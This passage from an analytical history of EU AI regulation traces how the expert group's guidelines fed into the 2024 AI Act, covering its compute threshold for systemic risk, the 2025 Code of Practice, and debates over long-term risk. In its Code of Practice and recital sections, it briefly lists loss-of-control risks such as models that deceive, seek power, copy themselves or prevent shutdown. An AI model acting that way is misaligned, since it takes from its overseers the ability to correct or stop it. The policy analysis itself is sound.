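The Commission built its April 2019 communication on the seven requirements. Its February 2020 White Paper set out two tests for deciding which AI systems needed binding rules. A system had to belong to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use also had to be risky. A hospital's appointment software would pass only the first test. The Commission made exceptions for some uses that it considered high-risk in any sector, including software that selects job applicants and remote biometric identification.

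Both tests apply only to systems in use, so the rules would not have covered a self-improving system still in the laboratory. The public consultation drew more than 1,200 replies but did not push the Commission in another direction. Respondents were most concerned about breaches of fundamental rights and about discrimination.

The Commission dropped the two-part test when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but kept the emphasis on use. It sorted systems by their *intended purpose*, the use for which the provider means them:

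- It proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities.
- Systems for listed purposes, such as hiring, exam marking and border control, would have to meet strict requirements.
- Chatbots and a few other systems would have to be open about what they are.
- Most other AI would face no new duties.

The AI Act proposal had no category for models with many purposes or for dangers that come from a system's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, urged legislators to cover general-purpose systems, and national governments began negotiating about them in late 2021. ChatGPT made the gap obvious a year later, so it is hard to know how much the institute's campaign contributed to closing it.

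### Systemic risk in the 2024 Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 with separate duties for *general-purpose AI models*, the large models that companies can adapt to many tasks. The strictest of these duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. This risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It could affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and spread widely through the products built on those models.

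A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations to train it. That many operations would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The Commission can also place models below this threshold in the class.

A regulator can apply the threshold without knowing what a model is for, which the expert group's approach did not allow. The amount of computation is the same whether customers use the model for shoe recommendations or chemistry. The threshold is still a crude measure, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. A model below the threshold in 2027 may be more capable than one above it in 2024.

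Companies with such models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they will reach it, so officials can learn about a large model while the company is still training it. This notification rule is a modest version of Avin and Belfield's 2019 suggestion that authorities monitor hardware and other inputs.

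Recital 110, part of the AI Act's stated reasons, lists dangers that include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The last item is close to the third example that the expert group gave in 2018, six years before the Act, and described as belonging to the very distant future.

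The Act does not mention human extinction, the danger that Delvaux named. The largest harm described in the recital is a chain of events that affects an entire city, field of activity or community. A company that applied the definition sensibly would still have to consider worse outcomes, because risks to society as a whole include its destruction.

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission received from independent experts in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, every signatory whose model poses systemic risk has to assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and *loss of control*. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model".

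The possible causes the experts listed include misalignment, deception, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. These are the dangers in the Omohundro-Bostrom theory that Häggström explained to the Parliament in 2017. The expert group's checklist had included a question about whether there was a stop button, and a company that signs the code also has to consider whether its model might prevent people from using one.

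The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating models, and requiring companies to reduce risks or withdraw models from the market. It can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that had models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

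The Act is still weak on models that stay in the laboratory. It does not cover models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. If the company intends to sell the model, the assessment must also cover risks from its development. But a company that used a powerful model only to design the next one could argue that the Act did not apply until it sold something. The expert group had worried about this kind of system in its draft guidelines.

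### What the Act took from the expert group

The expert group's influence on the AI Act is large, and most of it concerns systems with a definite use.

| Part of the Act | What the expert group contributed | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Seven principles in recital 27 | All seven, and legislators credit the group by name | Nothing |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | The Commission derived them from the guidelines | Checks before sale come from EU product safety law |
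| Levels of risk | Recommended a risk-based approach in 2019 | Product safety law, and a German ethics commission that proposed five levels in 2019 |
| Bans | Recommended a ban on mass scoring | Parliament added others, such as building face databases from the internet |
| Duty to reveal that a chatbot is a machine | Recommended in 2019 | The ethics advisers had raised the question in 2018 |
| Systemic risk of general-purpose models | Very little | International agreements of 2023 |

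The expert group's seven requirements became "non-binding ethical principles" in the AI Act. The Act's binding articles for high-risk systems cover data, records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security, and they include the "stop" button from the group's checklist. Legislators left societal and environmental well-being, the requirement that could most easily have covered catastrophic risk, largely to voluntary codes of conduct. It is also the hardest requirement to test. An inspector can check whether a hiring system keeps records, but would struggle to decide whether it is good for society.

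The passage on control draws instead on international texts. Its phrase about alignment with human intent appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023. The items on self-copying models and on chain reactions match a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published a few days earlier. Legislators acknowledge these sources in the recital by referring to what "international approaches" have identified. They could have taken the subject from the expert group's 2018 draft, but the group's final text no longer explained it.

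The AI Act also repeats two of the group's omissions, on weapons and on machine suffering. It excludes military AI, so it does not cover the weapons that Metzinger had wanted on the list of red lines. None of its provisions concerns machines that might suffer. Its rules on loss of control protect people from AI systems, but they would not stop a company from building a conscious one.

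## Why near-term trustworthiness prevailed

The expert group never made long-term risk part of its requirements for trustworthy AI, and between December 2018 and April 2019 it shortened the one paragraph it had written on the subject. A constant factor, such as the group's mandate, could explain the missing requirement. But it can't fully explain why the group shortened the paragraph, because it applied just as strongly in December, when the group published the longer version.

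Metzinger blamed industry for much of what went wrong, but there are at least four other explanations, and several could be true at once. The table shows the evidence one would expect to find if each were a main cause.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The mandate was to raise uptake and competitiveness | The group keeps what helps companies sell AI and drops the rest |
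| Industry members resisted anything that could alarm the public | The people who want the paragraph out come from industry |
| Many experts thought AGI unrealistic | Academics want it out too, and AGI fares worse than long-term risk in general |
| A rights-based method had no place for harm from systems nobody uses yet | Other bodies that start from rights also leave AGI out |
| Advocates of existential risk were few and divided | Supporters ask for different things, and hardly anyone defends the paragraph |

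### The mandate

When the Commission presented the final guidelines, its vice-president Andrus Ansip called ethical AI a "win-win proposition" that could give Europe a competitive advantage (AFP, *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence*, 2019). The High-Level Expert Group on AI had accepted the same aim in its draft, seeking "a climate most favourable to AI's beneficial innovation and uptake".

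This does much to explain why the seven requirements mostly concern things a buyer might ask about, such as accuracy and compensation, rather than extinction, which hardly any buyer asks about.

The mandate explains the rest of the group's work less well. The group backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, which would not help companies sell products such as accounting software. It later recommended a ban on mass scoring, which could only reduce companies' business. The Commission had also asked for advice on "long-term challenges", whatever it meant by the phrase.

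An interest in AI uptake can even be a reason to worry about rare disasters. In 2020 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argued in its reply to the Commission's White Paper, *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, that accidents and misuse could undermine the trust that the industry needs. This happened to nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, when Germany decided to close all its reactors, including ones that had run safely for decades. The expert group could have argued in the same way that a catastrophe with advanced AI would ruin the market for ordinary AI, but its draft did not, perhaps because few members thought such a catastrophe was realistic.

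### Industry

Industry members, the group's largest bloc, had the motive and the opportunity to keep frightening material out. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, had a central role in the drafting. According to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she was co-rapporteur for the assessment list and for the recommendations' chapter on governance and regulation, the two parts that most interested the association's members. These were also the places where the group could most easily have turned long-term risk into a question for developers or a rule for governments.

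The Center for Data Innovation warned the group about alarmists and argued that the EU could not influence AI ethics worldwide unless it became a leader in AI. On that view, every delay would lose Europe some moral influence as well as money. Orgalim, which represents technology industries and had a seat in the group, wanted more attention to the differences between sectors. Its *Europe's technology industries call for stronger sectoral approach in future EU guidelines* (2019) came out the day after the final guidelines. A sectoral approach makes sense for lifts and tractors, but a general system doesn't belong to any one sector.

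Industry influence does not seem to explain the cuts to the paragraph on longer-term concerns. The two members who reportedly threatened to leave over it, Dignum and Floridi, were academics, and it lost more of its text than the passages on near-term concerns that threatened companies' products.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) offer a rival account of what companies want. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they argue that a focus on extinction suits AI companies. If advanced AI stays under control, their profits are safe, and if it escapes control, profits no longer matter. Either way, the focus does them no harm now. If this had been true of the companies in the expert group, they should have welcomed the longer-term paragraph as a harmless distraction from the rules on scoring and surveillance.

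The two accounts probably fit different companies. Most of the industry members, such as Bosch and BMW, wanted to use AI in products, and talk of uncontrollable machines could only put off their customers. But for companies trying to build AGI, a warning that their technology may become extremely powerful is also a kind of advertisement. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies with the stated goal of building AGI. Of these, only Google DeepMind was represented in the group, through its owner, Google, and nothing in the published record shows that Google defended or attacked the paragraph.

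### Scepticism about AGI

Floridi had dismissed the danger in print before he joined the group. In his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he divided the debate into two "churches", believers and disbelievers in an intelligence explosion. He thought both were mistaken, but he was much closer to the disbelievers. He concluded that true AI was "not logically impossible" but "utterly implausible", because nobody knew how to begin to engineer it and people understood too little about their own brains.

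Floridi gave another reason in a newspaper article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. He argued that every computer is a version of the Turing machine, the mathematical model that sets the limits of what computers can do. He wrote that such a machine has no understanding or intuitions and is less intelligent than a mouse. He agreed with Hawking that full AI could end the human race, but said the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

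The Next Web (2016) published a rebuttal to Floridi that February, defending Hawking, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn and Floridi were therefore on opposite sides of a public argument more than two years before the Commission put them in the same group. The rebuttal was right that something can happen for the first time, but it relied on Moore's Law, the steady growth of computing power, and greater speed alone does not give computers general intelligence.

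Floridi's argument about understanding is weaker than it looks, because a system can be dangerous without understanding anything. A chess program may understand nothing about chess and still beat every human player. Some years later, Floridi's own *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* made a similar point, describing AI as "successful agency without intelligence", though it also called the science fiction scenarios "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible". But if a system can act successfully without intelligence, it could also successfully pursue a badly chosen goal, which is all the theory of instrumental goals requires, provided that the system is capable enough.

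His argument about engineering was stronger in 2016. If nobody knows how to start building a technology, it is reasonable to doubt that it will arrive soon, but that is a poor reason to rule it out. Engineers can improve a technology by trial and error without a theory of why it works. People made cheese for thousands of years before anyone knew about bacteria.

Researchers in the field were less dismissive. The best-known survey from this period, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) by Katja Grace and four colleagues, covered 352 machine learning researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, or by about 2061. The median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Almost half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and about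 one in eight wanted less.

There is reason to be cautious about these numbers. The same researchers expected it to take about 120 years for AI to automate all human jobs, though a machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job. The gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Loi and colleagues add that such surveys collect personal judgements, not frequencies observed in repeated trials. But this criticism also applies to confident claims that AGI is unrealistic, since nobody can calculate that from observed frequencies either.

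The survey gives more support to the expert group's claim that AGI was distant than to its claim that AGI was unrealistic. It doesn't show what the 52 members believed, and most of them did not work in machine learning. The final footnote is stronger and more direct evidence of their views. As Köver and Fanta quote it, "some of us" thought that such systems could be examples of long-term risks, while "many others" did not. This fits Smuha's account that the members disagreed about AGI, not about long-term risk in general.

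Opinion has shifted a long way since then. Grace and a larger team repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and the date for a 50% chance moved to 2047, about 14 years earlier than in the first survey. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that his company is "now confident" it knows how to build AGI, which Floridi thought nobody had any idea how to do, though Altman has an obvious commercial interest in being believed. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, says people still disagree about how and when AGI will arrive, but it attributes much of the recent progress to scaling (training models with more computation and data). Scaling does not depend on understanding the brain. METR also thinks that AI that automates AI research could speed up AGI's arrival, whereas the expert group had placed self-improving AGI in the very distant future.

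The members' doubts were understandable in 2019, when no company sold anything close to a general system. But the footnote that recorded them should have included their reasons, so that others could later check whether those reasons still held.

### A method built around uses

The group started from human rights and derived requirements for particular systems. This method involves asking whom a system affects, which of their rights is at stake, and how the system's owner can protect it. For software that sorts job applicants, the answers are the applicants, equal treatment, and a test for bias. A self-improving system in a laboratory has no users or applicants, so these questions have no answers yet.

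The problem is harder when harm is uncertain. If any risk of killing someone violated their right to life, nobody could drive a car. If only certain death violated it, a man could point a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a stranger and pull the trigger. Lawmakers therefore decide how much risk is acceptable, and for cars they can use accident records. There were no such records for AGI, and the group had concluded that nobody could compute the probability of very rare events.

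The European Group on Ethics provides some support for this explanation, because it also started from the EU's Treaties and Charter and left out AGI and extinction.

However, the method allowed for more attention to the future than the final text gave it. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI told developers to use rights and principles to "prospectively evaluate" the effects of AI on people and the common good. It also recommended that an internal and an external ethics expert accompany each project, because AI could have "unknown and unintended consequences". A company that followed this advice could have asked its expert about loss of control before its system had any users. The group could have written a similar requirement, so its method made the omission easy but did not force it.

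The group used the same rights-based method in December and in April, so the method can't explain the cut either. It does help explain why the paragraph was so easy to cut. The group had added the paragraph to the end of a chapter on rights without deriving it from any right, so an editor could remove it without changing anything else.

### Few advocates, with different aims

Tallinn and Metzinger were two of the group's 52 members. Tallinn worried most about misaligned AGI, and Metzinger about machines that could suffer. The draft paragraph covered both dangers in separate footnotes, so a sceptic who found one silly could easily dismiss the other.

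Outsiders who worked on catastrophic risk tended to make near-term arguments. Avin and Belfield's submission on security and misuse is the clearest example from the time of the draft. A year later, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did much the same in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (2020), welcoming the Commission's effort to create an "ecosystem of trust" and organising their reply around high-risk applications, mandatory requirements and checks on whether products comply. The Centre for the Governance of AI also wrote about trust, safety, rights and competitiveness.

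The replies from 2020 came too late to affect the guidelines. They may instead reflect the group's choice, because the Commission had by then settled the terms of the discussion, and officials would have had little use for a reply that ignored them. Only the submission on the draft is evidence of why the group made that choice, and it was one of more than 500.

It's also doubtful that more advocates would have been enough. In a group that works by consensus, a member's willingness to walk out can matter more than how many others share their view. If Metzinger and Tallinn had also threatened to leave, the chair would have faced losing members whichever way he decided, and might have looked for a better compromise than a footnote. No source reports that they made such a threat.

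### The OECD's principles

The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019, about six weeks after the expert group's final guidelines. Forty-two countries signed up to them. The principles come from a different group of experts, and governments outside Europe, including that of the United States, had to accept them. If the OECD principles also leave out long-term risk, causes specific to the EU's group matter less.

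The OECD has five principles for AI systems: inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. None of them is about AGI or extinction. The closest is the principle on robustness, security and safety, which calls for systems to function properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. Like the EU's requirements, it starts from how a system is used. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, found similar core values in the EU guidelines, the OECD framework and the British approach.

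This weakens the explanations that depend on who sat in the EU's group. Neither Dignum and Floridi's reported threats nor Metzinger's defeat by industry can explain what the OECD left out. The EU Charter can't fully explain that omission either, because it does not bind OECD members outside the EU, such as the United States and Japan.

The comparison is less useful for separating the remaining explanations. The OECD's main purpose is to promote economic growth, so its mandate resembled the Commission's. Experts everywhere had read the same sceptical arguments. The two bodies were also not fully independent, since OECD staff could attend the expert group's meetings as observers. Their similar conclusions may therefore have had a common cause, or one body may have influenced the other.

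In 2024 the OECD revised its principles and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. The OECD's economic purpose had not changed in those five years, but AI and expert opinion about it had. This slightly favours an explanation based on what experts believed about AI over one based on the mandate.

The OECD case also suggests that official principles at the time normally left out long-term risk, though the Smart Dubai principles included it. The EU's group was unusual in that the subject got into the draft at all, which probably depended on Metzinger. Members' scepticism about AGI is the best-supported reason for the later cut, and the tight deadline made a short compromise more attractive. Loi and colleagues noted at the time that critics thought the group had too little time to deliberate, with 14 working groups meeting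 in parallel. The method and mandate explain more about the seven requirements, which never included long-term risk. Industry seems to have mattered least here, though it mattered a great deal for the red lines.

### Present harms and accountable firms

Whether the group was right to leave out long-term risk is a separate question from whether its reasons were good.

The 2025 paper by Loi and colleagues is a developed version of the case for present harms. Michele Loi was also the principal author of the response that criticised the draft paragraph in 2019. AlgorithmWatch says that it takes long-term risks seriously and objects to making AGI the sole focus. The paper has three main criticisms of people who give priority to existential risk:

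- They treat AGI as inevitable, when it is a policy outcome that societies could promote or avoid.
- They multiply made-up probabilities by enormous numbers of future people, which looks rigorous and hides ignorance.
- They appear neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but their method pushes aside values that are hard to count, such as dignity and justice.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the second criticism. Suppose a government can either build a hospital that will save 10,000 lives or fund a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If 10 million billion people might live in the future, the project saves 10 million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the hospital. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the project saves eight lives on average, and the hospital is far better. The result depends almost entirely on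 how many people might live in the future and how much the project lowers the risk, and nobody knows either number.

Loi and colleagues have a point about this kind of calculation, but the expert group's paragraph did not depend on it. The paragraph mentioned neither future generations nor extinction, and in it the group asked only that people keep the scenarios in mind and invest in reducing uncertainty. Someone who counts only living people could support a project that lowers the risk by one in 100,000, because that would save 80,000 lives on average. That figure is equally uncertain, which is a reason to do the research the group asked for.

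The more practical complaint is that long-term risk takes attention and money from present harms. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, warn that the argument from extinction could draw both towards "hypothetical risks of a hypothetical technology". Their warning concerns technology leaders who talk about AGI, and they expressly do not extend it to every kind of existential risk from AI. Their main example of the argument's political influence is Britain. They report that 122 non-governmental organisations wrote to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, just before his 2023 AI summit. The organisations complained that industry voices dominated and that the organisers were neglecting the issues of the people the signatories represented.

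Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, directed to AI safety research. They also looked at job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 and found fewer research posts on the effects of AI on society than on speculative risks. Job advertisements are a rough measure, because a company might deal with discrimination through its lawyers or product teams. The spending figure is more reliable, but it doesn't show that the foundation would otherwise have paid for work on biased hiring software.

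The disputed paragraph diverted few resources from the expert group's other work. It was five sentences long in a 29-page draft and had no budget. The members did spend months arguing about it, and Loi claimed in a 2019 response that it would also damage their credibility. That may have been true, since an official who came across a mention of machine consciousness in a document on data protection might have taken the rest less seriously.

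The strongest argument for focusing on present harms is accountability. A firm whose software rejects disabled applicants can be identified and taken to court. A government that focuses on such firms can see whether its rules work and correct them. Loi and colleagues also think this focus protects the long term, because human rights violations can weaken democracy, and weak democracies may fail to cooperate against larger dangers. They admit that this needs more research. Holding firms to account is worthwhile even if it does not reduce existential risk.

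### What early attention could have bought

Those who think the group should have paid more attention to existential risk can reply that doing so in 2019 would have taken little effort. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* argues more generally that policymakers have a duty to protect current and future generations, so when some experts claim that AI could transform society, somebody should investigate the claim rigorously, without having to believe it first.

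The draft guidelines contained the claim that all current AI was domain-specific, which officials could have checked every year. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could translate, summarise and answer questions without engineers rebuilding it for each job. Anyone responsible for checking the claim would have had to qualify it. Almost a year later, the Commission proposed an AI Act with no category for models with many purposes. Having five officials watch for such changes between the draft guidelines and the proposal would have taken less than 12 years of working time in total.

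This argument looks stronger in hindsight than it is. The group's examples in 2018 were conscious machines, moral agents and self-improving AGI, so officials might have spent those years studying machine consciousness. A request for research into long-term risks would probably have achieved little on its own. Parliament had made one in 2017, and the Commission still left general-purpose models out of its AI Act proposal four years later. Any benefit would have depended on giving someone the job of looking for these risks, which the group did not propose.

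Another objection is that early regulation can be premature or too prescriptive and can stifle valuable innovation, as Floridi wrote in 2019. This is a good argument against setting limits on AGI in 2019, when nobody knew what it would look like, but a much weaker one against monitoring, which forbids nothing. Floridi also argued in the same article that the crucial questions about AI "should not be answered through trial and error". That principle applies most strongly to a catastrophe that people could not survive, because they could not learn from it.

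### One set of safeguards for both

Some researchers think the choice between the two sides is partly false. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue that the usual division mixes up four questions: whether the AI exists yet, how long its effects last, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. For example, a government might use existing AI to rig an election and then stay in power for a century, which would be both an extreme and a lasting harm. The expert group's heading, "longer-term concerns", made these questions easy to confuse.

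Charlotte Stix, who coordinated the expert group in its last period, and Matthijs Maas make a political argument in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They use the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. In the consultation on the draft, for example, Avin and Belfield wanted protection for whistleblowers, and so did Loi and colleagues, who wanted to remove the longer-term paragraph. A law that protects an engineer who reports a biased system would also protect one who reports a dangerous one. Maas and Whittlestone followed this approach when they joined Belfield in replying to the White Paper.

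Loi and colleagues accept that work on present harms and work on existential risk could in theory support each other. They think cooperation breaks down once one side ranks existential risk above everything else, because present harms then always come second. That is a fair objection to a partner who insists on the ranking, but the agreement Stix and Maas describe does not require the partners to rank anything until they have to divide a budget. An inspector's right to examine a company's model costs the same whether she is looking for discrimination or for signs that the model deceives its testers. The two searches need different tests, and the two sides would start to argue over paying for them.

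The shared measures also cover only present harms. Someone who cares only about those harms has little reason to inspect a laboratory system that has no customers, and no reason to ask whether it can suffer. Somebody has to argue for each of these on its own merits. In the expert group, Metzinger argued for considering machine suffering, but there is no record of who, if anyone, argued for inspecting laboratory systems.
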